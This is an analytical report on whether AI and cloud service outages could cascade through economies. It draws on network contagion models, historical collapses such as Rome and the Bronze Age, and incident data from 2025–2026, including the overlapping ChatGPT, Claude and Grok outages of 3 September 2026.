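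### A loss that creditors share

In Watts's model, a neighbour has either failed or not. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) instead models banks that pass on losses of a specific amount, which their creditors can split.

In a small example that follows their rules, ten banks each earn 100 and owe 95 to outsiders such as depositors, staff and the tax office, who must be paid first. That leaves each bank 5 to spare. Each bank also owes 100 to other banks and is owed 100 by them, which cancels out as long as everyone pays. Then one bank's earnings fall by 38.

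If the banks form a ring, in which each owes all its debt to the next, the unlucky bank uses up its own 5 and leaves its creditor 33 short. The creditor absorbs 5 and leaves the next bank 28 short, and so on. Seven banks default before the loss is small enough for the next bank to absorb. If each bank instead owes an equal amount to every other (a complete network), the nine creditors lose less than 4 each and all survive.

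A fall of 70 reverses the advantage. Each of the nine creditors in the complete network now loses more than 7, so they all default. Two separate groups of five, each complete within itself, do better because the second group has no claims on the first.

| Arrangement of the ten banks | Defaults after a loss of 38 | Defaults after a loss of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
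| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

The turning point is a loss equal to the total spare money in the network, *n*(*a* − *v*), where *n* is the number of banks, *a* is what each earns and *v* is what each owes outsiders. Here it is 10 × (100 − 95) = 50. Acemoglu and his co-authors prove that when the loss is smaller than this and the debts between banks are large, the complete network is the safest arrangement and the ring is the most fragile. When the loss is larger, the complete network is as fragile as the ring, and groups of banks with only weak links between the groups are safer than either.

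Separating the banks into groups protects the other banks partly by shifting losses to the failed bank's outside creditors. They lose 45 of the 70 in the separate groups, compared with 20 in the complete network.

Several shocks at once lower the turning point. With *p* banks in trouble, each can lose only *n*(*a* − *v*)/*p* before the complete network becomes dangerous. This arithmetic underlies synchronous failure, since ten banks that would easily survive one loss of 30 cannot survive two at once.

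These results depend on debt being a fixed obligation. A debtor that has a good year still pays only what it owes, so its extra gains don't offset losses elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if partners shared gains and losses alike, a ring would be as stable as any other regular arrangement.

### Two networks that need each other

A bank can lose part of a loan, but a computer that loses its electricity stops working entirely. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. Both must also be connected to the main cluster of their own network. When a station fails, its computer fails too. This may cut other computers off from their main cluster, so they also fail and shut down their stations.

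Take a single random network first. Let *k* be the average number of links per member, *p* the share of members that survive the initial damage, and *S* the share still working when everything has settled. A member works if it survived and has at least one link to the working cluster. The chance that it has no such link is e^(−*kS*), so

*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*)).

In a pair of interdependent networks, a member needs a link to the working cluster and its partner needs one too. The bracket is therefore squared:

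*S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))².

Because of the square, the pair needs *p* to be above about 2.455/*k* to keep a working cluster, while a single network needs only 1/*k*. With four links per member, a single network breaks up completely only when fewer than 25% of its members survive the initial damage, while the pair collapses when fewer than 61% do.

The pair also collapses suddenly. If the initial damage removes 35% of the members, a single network ends with 59% working and the pair with 46%. If it removes 40%, the single network still has 53% working, but the pair has none.

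The 40% case looks almost stable for a while. The formulas of Buldyrev and colleagues give the damage after each round of failures passing back and forth. The share still working falls from 60% to 34% in five rounds, then by only about 1.5 percentage points a round for the next five. The decline then speeds up, and by the fifteenth round nothing works.

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) explains this plateau by comparing failures to a population. At the critical point, each failure causes one more on average, like parents who have one surviving child each. Many chains of failures die out by chance. But every failure also thins the network, so later failures cause slightly more than one each on average, and a chain that lasts long enough grows explosively. An epidemic tends to slow down instead, because each infection leaves fewer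 people to infect.

The length of the plateau and the number of initial failures needed for a given chance of collapse both grow with the cube root of the network's size. In a network a thousand times as large and already at its critical point, the plateau lasts ten times as many rounds. The same chance of collapse requires ten times as many initial failures, but they make up a share of the network only one hundredth as large. A long plateau gives engineers time to act if each round takes hours, but in an automated system a round might take seconds.

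How a shock spreads also depends on the distance between connected members. In the simulations in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions* (2026), damage grew gradually when members of a network depended only on nearby members, but the network collapsed abruptly once dependence reached beyond a critical distance. Cloud services make users dependent over long distances, since a hospital may run its software in a data centre on the other side of the country.

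Physicists have also produced the abrupt collapse in a laboratory. *Multilayer network science* (2025), a review of the field, describes an experiment with two superconducting layers. When a grain in one layer loses its superconductivity, it gives off heat, which causes grains in the other layer to lose theirs. The experiment confirms the mathematics for a material with known links, but it can't show that an economy has links of this kind.

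### Work that moves to the survivors

When one AI provider fails, its customers may send their work to another. This helps the customers but can overload the second provider. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) modeled a network in which every member had enough capacity for its normal load plus a fixed percentage of headroom. When one member was removed, its traffic took other routes, and any member whose new load exceeded its capacity also failed.

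For AI providers the headroom needed to avoid this follows in two lines. Set total demand at 1 and let the failed provider's share be *s*. The others normally carry 1 − *s*, and with headroom *h* they can carry (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*). To serve everyone they need

(1 − *s*)(1 + *h*) = 1, so *h* = *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Provider that fails | Its share | Headroom the others need |
|---|---|---|
| Largest of three | 50% | 100% |
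| Second of three | 30% | 43% |
| Smallest of three | 20% | 25% |
| Any of five equal providers | 20% | 25% |

An uneven market needs much more total spare capacity than an even one. In the market of three, the two smaller providers have to double their capacity in case the largest fails, which requires spare capacity equal to 50% of total demand. The largest needs 43% headroom in case the second-largest fails, which adds another 21% of total demand. Together, the three need spare capacity equal to 71% of total demand, while five equal providers need only 25%. By Menlo's figures, Anthropic has 55% of spending, so the other providers would need 122% headroom to cover its loss, although spending is only a rough guide to computing use.

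The rule assumes that all the work moves and spreads over the remaining providers in proportion to their size. If only half of it moves, the others need half the headroom, but the customers who stay behind have no service. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, reports that most developers of AI applications keep a "hot" backup with a different provider, already running and able to take over at once. It gives this as a reason why one provider's failure would not stop every application. That is right if the other providers have enough headroom. Otherwise, the applications switching to their backups will overload those providers within minutes.

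How a provider behaves when it reaches capacity matters as much as how much capacity it has. Suppose five equal providers can each handle 20% more than their normal load, and one fails. The other four can serve 96% of total demand. If they turn away or delay the excess requests, the shortfall is 4%. Under Motter and Lai's rule, an overloaded member stops completely, so all four fail and nobody has any service. A provider that can turn away or delay excess requests is therefore much safer than the model implies.

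### Why hubs are strong and dangerous

A hub is a member with far more links than most, such as the only exchange connecting a hundred offices. If one of these 101 members fails at random, there is a 99% chance that it is an office, and the other offices are hardly affected. If the exchange fails, none of the offices can communicate with each other.

Real networks with hubs behave similarly. Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, found that removing up to 2.5% of the Internet's nodes at random did not lengthen the routes between the rest. That was more than seven times the actual failure rate of its routers, 0.33%. But the World Wide Web broke into isolated pieces when they removed the 6.7% of its nodes with the most links.

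Losing a hub does more damage when its load shifts to other members. In a network of 5,000 members with a few large hubs and 20% spare capacity, Motter and Lai found that removing the most heavily loaded member disabled or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Removing a random member did little. Even with 100% spare capacity, removing the most heavily loaded member shrank the connected part of the network by over a fifth. When every member had exactly three links, 5% spare capacity was enough to prevent a cascade. On a map of the power grid of the western United States, the loss of one heavily loaded station left less than half the grid connected, even with 100% spare capacity.

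Hubs lose their advantage against random failure when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev and colleagues point out that a hub in one network may rely on a member of the other that has only one link. The hub then fails as easily as that member does.

These comparisons assume that a hub is as likely to fail as any other node. A large AI provider may be more reliable, but it is also a more attractive target for attackers. The models show how far the damage might spread once a hub has failed, but its failure rate has to be estimated from outage records.

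### Density, centralisation and world trade

Vié and Morales (2019), in *How connected is too connected*, compared adding links with concentrating them. In their model a producer without partners makes one unit, and a producer with *n* partners makes 2*n*, because it can combine their inputs. But it makes nothing if one of them fails. With a failure probability of *p*, its expected output is

2*n*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

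If *p* is 20%, a producer without partners makes 0.8 units on average. With four partners it makes 3.3, but with twenty it makes only 0.5, less than it would alone. If *p* is 1%, the same twenty partners raise its output to almost 33. Dense networks are therefore the most productive when failures are rare, but they are also the first to lose output when failures become more common.

Vié and Morales ran 10,000 trials with 100 producers for each setting, and counted a collapse whenever total output fell below what the producers would have made alone. Collapse went from unlikely to almost certain over a narrow range of failure probabilities. Adding links lowered that range, as did concentrating a fixed number of links on a few hubs. Output fell more sharply in the networks with hubs.

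In the model, the world trade network became more sensitive to failure between 1962 and 2012 and was most sensitive in 2007, just before the financial crisis. Collapse was certain once each country had a 2% chance of failing.

The rising trend is plausible, but the 2% figure comes mainly from the severe assumption that losing one trading partner stops a country's entire output. Real countries lose minor partners without shutting down. The model links any two countries that traded in a given year, and a country with 150 such partners, each with a 2% chance of failing, would have a 95% chance of producing nothing.

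This assumption also explains why Vié and Morales find dense networks more dangerous, while Watts finds them safer. In Watts's model, what matters is the share of a firm's partners that has failed, so a firm with many partners can withstand the loss of one. In Vié and Morales's model, every partner is essential, so each additional one adds another way to fail. AI services include both kinds of link. The bank from the first section is safer with a second AI provider that can do the same task, but a fraud check that needs an AI provider, a cloud provider and a separate identity service fails when any of the three does.

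### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar worry by studying accidents instead of equations. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, the accident resulted from four failures that the operators could easily have handled one at a time. Three of them had happened before. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

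Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because he thinks the system's design makes it inevitable, even if it is very rare. Two features have to be present:

- **Complex interactions.** Parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee. On an assembly line a fault affects the next step, which is easy to follow. In a chemical plant that uses the waste heat of one process to run another, it can reappear somewhere unexpected.
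- **Tight coupling.** A university has plenty of complex interactions but is loosely coupled. Someone can replace an absent teacher or postpone a class, so small failures stay small.

Tight coupling and strange interactions are also hard to manage together, because tight coupling requires quick decisions by someone who can see the whole system, while strange interactions require people close to the machinery who can work out what is happening. When a bank rents an AI model, these people work for different companies. The bank's staff can't see inside the AI provider, whose engineers can't tell which of the bank's processes depend on the model.

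Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that adding safeguards can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives another example from the Fermi reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of metal installed there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

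But Dulac and her co-authors think Perrow is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also simplify a system or loosen its links. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. For AI services, a similar approach would mean moving customers to a backup provider gradually, with the most urgent tasks first, so that the backup has time to reject what it can't handle.

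Perrow's theory is difficult to test because it gives no rate at which normal accidents should occur and allows for long quiet periods. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. The theory is more useful for finding weak points in a design than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

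### Matching the models to AI, and the missing data

Each model fits a different form of dependence and needs different data.

| What happens after an AI failure | Model that fits | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Firms stop paying or shipping because enough of their partners have | Watts | Who deals with whom, and what share of its partners each firm can lose |
| Firms lose money and can't repay their lenders | Acemoglu and colleagues | Who owes whom, and how much spare money each has |
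| Two services fail because each needs the other | Buldyrev and colleagues | Which services need each other and have no substitute |
| Customers move to other AI providers | Motter and Lai | How much work would move, and how much headroom the others have |

The third row would apply if, for example, a cloud provider's engineers relied on an AI model to diagnose faults and that model ran on the same cloud. An outage would then also disable the model the engineers needed to diagnose it.

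The loss of a critical node can harm its customers without a cascade, so the number of customers is a better guide to the damage than the links between them. A mistake in a shared model also reaches all its users directly. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, show this for AI agents, systems that take actions instead of only making predictions. When agents share an underlying model, adding more of them cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out but the mistake they share does not.

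Most of the data in the last column of the table are missing. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a firm can see its own suppliers but not whether other firms in its sector depend on the same ones. AI developers and regulators also struggle to track all the applications that a single model supports, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Without these data, none of the four models can predict whether an AI outage would spread, how far it would go or which firm would fail next. Small differences in the missing numbers can decide the outcome. In Watts's network with an average of three links per firm, if firms fail after losing 18% of their partners, each failure endangers 1.9 more firms on average and a cascade can grow. If the threshold is 26%, a single partner's failure can bring down only firms with three links or fewer, so each failure endangers an average of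 0.6 more firms and the cascade dies out. Nobody has measured where this threshold lies for real firms.

In *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure*, Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger (2025) fitted a model to the recession of 2007–2009. It explains about two thirds of the variation in losses between the countries that lost money, but it leaves open when more connections absorb a shock and when they spread it, because it assumes that a worldwide cascade has already begun. They considered adding a threshold like Watts's, which would let some countries escape, but say the main difficulty is estimating its real value. Their results also depend heavily on substitutes. In their scenario of a war between India and Pakistan, the median estimate of the worldwide loss is $812 billion if trade stays as it is, but the loss would not spread beyond the two countries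 if every other country could redirect all its trade with them.

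## Do other ancient economies show the same pattern, and does it apply to AI?

One collapse around 1200 BCE, with a disputed cause, can't establish that interdependent economies tend to fail together. Researchers have made similar arguments about the cities of the Indus Valley, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, which declined after about 1900 BCE. They have also made them about the western half of the Roman Empire, which broke up in the fifth century CE and for which there is far better evidence.

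### How Rome's western provinces lost their ordinary goods

The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins measures the Roman economy by its cheap goods. Oxford University Press' *The Fall of Rome* (2005), an excerpt from his book, describes a north Italian peasant who might eat off tableware from near Naples, keep oil or wine in a North African jar and sleep under a tiled roof. Production was also on a large scale. Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it* mentions kilns at La Graufesenque, in southern France, that fired 30,000 pots at a time. A hill in Rome some 50 metres high consists entirely of broken oil jars, mostly from southern Spain. *Monte Testaccio* (Ward-Perkins, 2005) gives an estimate of about 53 million jars. Ward-Perkins treats the hill as exceptional because the state supported these imports.

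Almost all of this disappeared from the West between the fifth and seventh centuries. Northern Italian kitchens had once held jugs, plates, casseroles and mixing bowls, but by the seventh century the standard vessel was a simple round cooking pot. North African potters kept exporting until the late seventh century, but to fewer and fewer places, and in the end only to a few privileged centres such as Rome. Ward-Perkins notes that southern Italy and the Rhineland did better because some regional potteries there survived.

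Britain lost the most. *A Return to Prehistory?* (Ward-Perkins, 2005) recounts how builders there gave up mortared stone and brick, and potters gave up the wheel for almost 300 years. Politics or fashion might explain why people stopped building in a Roman style, but a potter's wheel is only a quicker way to make a pot. Ward-Perkins suggests that too few customers were left to support a specialist potter, though he admits this is hard to believe.

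Before the Roman conquest of 43 CE, southern Britain already had regional potteries, silver coins and coastal settlements that lived partly from trade. After Roman rule ended, Britain fell well below that level and took until about 700 to recover, so it lost more than the Romans had added.

The blog post *The Danger of Specialization* (Laudator Temporis Acti, 2021) reprints the passage in which Ward-Perkins explains why. Good, cheap products from distant workshops had driven out local skills and local trade, so when the workshops failed, people couldn't immediately go back to making things for themselves.

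The archaeology shows the loss more clearly than its cause. Ward-Perkins concedes that the fall in the quantity of pottery is very hard to prove, although excavators notice it at once. At Luna, a port in northern Italy where he dug, African sherds from the third and fourth centuries are abundant, while sixth-century ones are rare enough to be exciting. Historians also disagree about how much there was to lose. Cameron, Ward-Perkins and Whitby (2001), in *Specialized production and exchange*, ask whether Rome had one linked economy or many local ones held together only by the state's demands and some luxury trade. If the economies were mostly local, far fewer people depended on distant specialists.

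Ward-Perkins ties the timing of the economic collapse to the empire's political end, and uses specialisation to explain why the damage was so deep and lasted so long. He does not argue that specialisation caused the empire to fall, so his claim differs from the Bronze Age cascade argument, in which the loss of two states brings down the others.

### Tainter: when solving problems stops paying

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter looks for the cause inside the society. He thinks societies become more complex mostly to solve problems. They add officials, forts and canals, and then have to maintain them. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies* (1996), he argues that the returns on this complexity diminish until the society either finds more energy to sustain it or collapses.

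Suppose a kingdom's first fort uses 10 tons of grain a year and prevents the loss of 50 tons to raids. A second and a third fort each use the same amount but save only 20 and 8 tons. Together the forts still look worthwhile, since they save 78 tons and use 30. But the third fort uses 2 tons more than it saves each year, so the kingdom has less grain when a drought comes.

If Tainter is right, the cost of running the Roman state should have been rising faster than the benefits before the fall, whereas if Ward-Perkins is right, the economy could have been thriving until war and political breakdown disrupted it. Pottery can't show which theory is right, because it reflects what people could buy, not what their government cost them. Both could also be right, since an overstretched state could have failed first and its specialised economy could then have fallen further than a simple one would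 have.

Tainter's theory is hard to test because nobody has a common unit for the benefits of an army, a law court and a canal. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) turns the theory into a model of energy passing through a society, but describes the origins of collapse as still debated.

### A Byzantine model that misses its own date

Three physicists in Mexico, Bernal-Alvarado, Delepine and Pinedo Guadarrama, tried to measure fragility from maps of trade routes in *Structural Divergence of the Roman–Byzantine Trade Network, 0–1453 CE* (2026). They mapped the road, river and sea links between 2,599 places and followed the network decade by decade. In the East, they followed it until 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, the capital of the eastern (Byzantine) empire.

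They looked for loops, because a loop gives a merchant a second way round if one road closes. To find them, they first linked only places with cheap journeys between them, then gradually admitted more expensive ones. A loop counts for more if it stays open over a wide range of costs. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the loops' shares of the total, the index is

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …).

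A single loop scores 0, and *n* equally important loops score ln *n*. In the first two centuries CE, the East averaged 3.58, equivalent to about 36 equal loops, and the West averaged 1.36, equivalent to about four. By 476, the conventional date for the fall of the western empire, the West's score had dropped to 0.524. The researchers propose this value as a threshold below which the Roman system could no longer route around damage.

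Byzantium does not fit the pattern. The index for the territory it controlled dropped below the 0.524 threshold in 510 and averaged 0.35 or less in every period from 541 to 1070, but the empire survived. The average then rose above the threshold during the last four centuries of the empire, as it lost most of its remaining land. Bernal-Alvarado and colleagues attribute the rise to this shrinkage, since a small, compact territory forms short loops easily. If so, a high score doesn't reliably indicate safety.

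They therefore built a second index that also credits Byzantium with some of the trade outside its borders, and set its one free constant so that the result would equal 0.524 in 1453. This means they assumed that the two collapses match rather than finding that they do. When they varied the uncertain inputs in 10,000 simulations, the predicted dates centred on 1313, and 95% fell between 1270 and 1380. Practically none were as late as 1453. Elsewhere in the paper, the central date is 1301, with a range from 1124 to 1469. The model can't be used to date a future collapse, because the simulations centred on a date 140 years earlier than the one it was tuned to.

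The paper also finds that trade outlasted Byzantine rule, but this follows largely from how the trade network is set up. The network keeps all 1,938 places until 1450, whoever governed them, and only the cost of travelling between them changes.

*Topological Signatures of Imperial Stress* (Bernal-Alvarado, Delepine and Pinedo Guadarrama, 2026), an earlier paper on the same routes, has a similar problem. The researchers entered the known crises by hand, for example multiplying road costs by 3.1 for the civil wars and invasions of the third century, so the network unsurprisingly looks strained in those decades. The paper also found no lasting loops in the West, but the researchers later withdrew that result because their data had covered only 49 western places, with none in Italy or Gaul (roughly modern France). The newer version has 987 western places, but only nine are in Gaul, compared with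 443 in Spain and Portugal.

The difference between East and West may shrink as the data improve. If it holds up, it is evidence against a simple link between dense connections and collapse, because the East had more alternative routes and lasted almost a thousand years longer.

### Hubs in the Indus Valley?

The Indus cities used the same weights, brick proportions and stone seals across more than a million square kilometres, yet archaeologists have found no palaces or royal tombs. Mahesh (2026), in *Asynchronous Barter, Periodic Reconciliation*, suggests that merchant guilds ran the cities as a trading network, with a few guilds and cities as hubs. In Mahesh's account, the cities lasted 700 years because hub networks are resilient to random losses, and they ended because hubs failed.

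The evidence comes mostly from seals. Of 1,048 seals, 800 show a unicorn. In a separate catalogue of 500 unicorn seals, the stand in front of the animal comes in 139 varieties, a few common and many rare. Mahesh interprets each variety as the emblem of a guild and treats the uneven counts as a sign of hubs.

But the number of seals a guild left behind doesn't measure how many partners it had. Mahesh acknowledges that archaeologists can't identify who traded with whom, and that clan marks could produce similar counts. The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. Networks with hubs often follow a power law, a curve with a few very large values and many small ones. With only 18 animal and other motifs common enough to include, a power law fits no better than a lognormal curve, which can arise without any network.

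Even if there were hubs, someone would have to show that they failed before the places that relied on them. Mahesh mentions shifting rivers and the loss of trade with Mesopotamia as possible causes, but doesn't say when any hub failed. The explanation is also too flexible, since it would fit just as well if the cities had lasted 300 years or 1,500.

### The economies that did not collapse

Even a well-documented collapse is weak evidence of how dangerous connections are, because people study collapses more than survivals. Tainter tested his theory mainly on three societies that collapsed: the Roman Empire, the Maya and Chaco, in what is now New Mexico, according to the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, which published extracts from his 1988 book.

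If 8 of 40 well-connected economies collapsed, and 16 of 40 isolated ones did, connection would have halved the risk. But a historian who read only about the 8 connected failures would find merchants, broken trade routes and hungry cities every time, and might conclude that connection caused the collapses. The isolated failures are also easier to miss, because a village that starves after a bad harvest leaves no royal letters or imported pottery.

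The count should also include the shocks that connected economies survived. The Roman Empire survived a major epidemic in the late second century and decades of civil war in the third before its western half failed in the fifth. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to list every comparable shock to connected and isolated economies and record how often a general collapse followed in each group. Neither Ward-Perkins nor the 2026 preprints do this.

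It helps a little to compare places that faced some of the same troubles, such as the eastern and western Roman empires, or Cyprus and Greece in the Bronze Age. But each pair differed in more than their trade. Constantinople, for instance, was much harder to capture than Rome.

### What would correspond to what

Any comparison with AI has to begin by deciding which parts correspond.

| | Late Bronze Age | Roman West | AI services |
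|---|---|---|---|
| Member | State or city | Workshop, merchant or household | AI provider, cloud provider or customer |
| Link | Alliance or shipment | Sale of everyday goods | Request to a model, and its answer |
| Hardest thing to replace | Tin | Specialists' skills | Computing power, or a model already tested for the task |

Bronze Age states traded with one another as peers, so trouble had to spread from state to state. AI services are more like the trade in African tableware, in which a few large producers supplied customers across the western Mediterranean who mostly did not deal with one another. Losing such a supplier is critical-node loss. For AI, the problem Ward-Perkins studied, whether customers can manage without the supplier, therefore matters more than which member fails first.

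The African exports dwindled over more than a century and the Greek palaces fell over about twenty years, but an AI service can stop within minutes, too fast for customers to find a replacement. But an outage does lasting harm only if it continues after customers' reserves run out. A king who missed one shipment of tin could still use the swords he already had. A bank that relies on AI to check card payments has no such reserve, because it can't check payments that nobody has made yet, though its customers may have cash. Refused payments would be a nuisance for a few hours but could put shops out of business if they continued for a few weeks.

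The ancient cases differ most from AI in how recovery works. A potter's skill existed only in people who practised it, and a generation without customers could end it. An ordinary outage leaves an AI model's files, chips and engineers in place, so the service can resume as it was. The provider also still has customers who want the service back, whereas British potters, on Ward-Perkins's account, had lost theirs. The ancient cases are a closer match if a provider goes bankrupt or a war destroys its data centres, because a copy of a model is useless without hardware to run it. They are also a closer match if a customer's own staff have forgotten how to do the work.

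Egypt's Bronze Age administrators in Canaan responded to drought by breeding hardier cattle and growing more grain, but they couldn't know how long the drought would last or what was happening across the whole region. Similarly, an AI provider's engineers can see requests fail in real time, but they can't tell which of their customers' payments or deliveries have stopped.

### Questions to ask, but no odds

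The Roman case suggests asking whether a cheap shared service is eliminating the alternatives that people would need if it failed. Local potters in Britain lost their trade because customers bought something better, though nobody intended to abolish local pottery. A bank that moves its fraud checks to a rented AI model can look for the same process by asking who still maintains the old system, who pays for it while the new one works, and when anyone last ran it on real payments.

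Tainter (2011) argues in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability* that solving problems usually requires more resources. This applies to reducing dependence on one AI provider by adding a backup, which requires contracts, testing and software to switch between the two. A second provider may be well worth the expense, but a fourth may cost more than it saves.

These cases can't be used to estimate how likely an AI failure is to spread through an economy, or when that might happen. The number of connected economies that survived similar shocks is unknown, and AI services differ from ancient trade in the features that matter most, speed and recovery. Outage records are a better guide to how often AI and cloud services fail and how long they stay down.

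## What have outages of AI and cloud services shown?

### How often AI services fail

Four AI services had 51 disruption days between them in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Ookla*, a summary from the engineers' association IEEE ComSoc. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where people report trouble with online services, and its analysts count a disruption day whenever complaints about a service exceed ten times that service's own daily median. Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, Google's Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and OpenAI's ChatGPT for two.

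Part of the increase reflects Claude's growing popularity, since more users send more complaints even if the service is no worse. Complaints about Claude averaged 2,830 a day in March 2026, three times as many as in February. If Claude's median was below 283 complaints a day, an average day in March counted as a disruption. But the total for the other three services at least doubled, from at most 6 disruption days in early 2025 to 12 in early 2026.

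User complaints are a quick, independent sign of trouble but a poor measure of harm, because automated systems such as fraud checks don't report their errors to sites like Downdetector. Downdetector can also fail along with the services it tracks. IsDown's *Downdetector.com, API and Explorer* (2025) records about 22 hours of trouble at the site in November 2025, which Ookla linked to a Cloudflare outage.

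AI providers publish their own availability figures, usually for the previous 90 days. The figures below come from Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. The API matters most to the bank because it is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.

| Service | 90 days ending | Available | Time lost |
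|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Late April 2026 | 99.05% | About 20 hours |
| Claude API | Early September 2026 | 99.5% | 11 hours |
| Claude website | Early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13 hours |
| ChatGPT | Early September 2026 | 99.64% | 8 hours |
| OpenAI API | Early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |

These percentages can leave out failures that affect only some users. On 4 September, OpenAI still listed its programming tool Codex as 100% available, although some users had been unable to open it the day before.

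### What the incident logs add

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) collected 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026. The 17 companies that build their own models had 709 disruptions to developers' services that lasted between an hour and a day, averaging 3.6 hours. At least one of the 17 had such a disruption about 14% of the time.

The companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports. When they did give a cause, they attributed 27% of these disruptions to their cloud provider, 20% to a change to software or settings, 19% to too much demand, 15% to bugs and 14% to network routing. Companies may be more willing to explain an outage when a supplier is to blame.

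Most failures inside a large provider seem to stay small. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), three Microsoft engineers, studied 156 serious incidents in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 96% affected a single endpoint, an address to which customers' software sends requests. However, the study included only incidents of severity 2 and 2.5, on a scale where 0 is the most critical, so it would probably exclude the widest outages.

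*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri et al., 2025) compared the logs of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024 to find out whether services fail together. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the other two had at least an 80% chance of having one on the same day. OpenAI kept its services better separated, and its API had an outage on 49% of the days when ChatGPT did.

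Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different providers and suggest using one provider as a backup for another. But in their data, ChatGPT had outages on 7 of the 29 days when Claude did (24%), compared with 11% of all days. The difference could easily be chance in such a small sample, and some of it may come from both companies having more failures on weekdays. The logs also date from a time when OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Anthropic on Google's, and the two companies now share several suppliers.

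### 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, US time. This account draws on Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and the incident times that Notebookcheck took from the providers.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 13:23 | Several Claude models began returning errors |
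| 13:30 | Grok failed on the web, in its apps and through its API |
| 14:43 | A routing error began to shut some users out of ChatGPT and Codex |
| 15:17 | OpenAI applied a fix, but a second period of errors followed |
| 16:16 | Anthropic's incident ended |
| 16:55 | OpenAI marked its incident as resolved |
| 17:07 | Grok recovered, after 3 hours and 37 minutes |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Anthropic's recovery. Some ChatGPT users may have had access for part of that time, after the 15:17 fix.

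The failures also affected products that run on the same models. Anthropic's API went down, along with its programming tool Claude Code and its office assistant Cowork. OpenAI's Codex and the version of Grok built into the social network X also failed. A bank that used Claude through Anthropic's API to check for fraud could have lost that check for almost three hours.

OpenAI blamed the routing error and Anthropic an "infrastructure issue". SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre. It apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. Anthropic rents computing power in Memphis from SpaceXAI's parent company, and Claude and Grok failed within about seven minutes of each other. A common cause for those two failures is therefore plausible, but neither company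 has confirmed it.

OpenAI's problems are harder to connect to Memphis because they started more than an hour later. Some news outlets blamed Microsoft's cloud instead, but Notebookcheck found no matching incident in Microsoft's records. CircleID reports that Amazon and Cloudflare had not announced a major failure either. Gemini users also complained, but Google did not confirm an outage.

OpenAI's part in the 3 September overlap may have been a coincidence. The failures that day were partial, so Wu's count, which includes partial disruptions, is probably a better guide than the providers' own availability figures. Wu's count for 22 months is 887 hours of disruption at OpenAI and 838 hours at Anthropic, which would overlap by chance for about two hours a month. By the providers' figures, ChatGPT and Claude's website would be down together for only about three minutes every 90 days if they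 failed independently, and 93 minutes of overlap would take about eight years to accumulate.

### Do customers overwhelm the rival they switch to?

By the headroom rule, one provider's outage could also overload another, especially if the largest provider fails. Many people could switch quickly because they already use more than one chatbot. In the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), only 17.6% of 170 active AI chatbot users relied on a single one.

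In June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity also failed during a ChatGPT outage, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Perplexity told visitors it was over capacity because of a surge in requests, which is consistent with ChatGPT users switching to it. Claude's website showed an error in displaying its pages, which could have had another cause.

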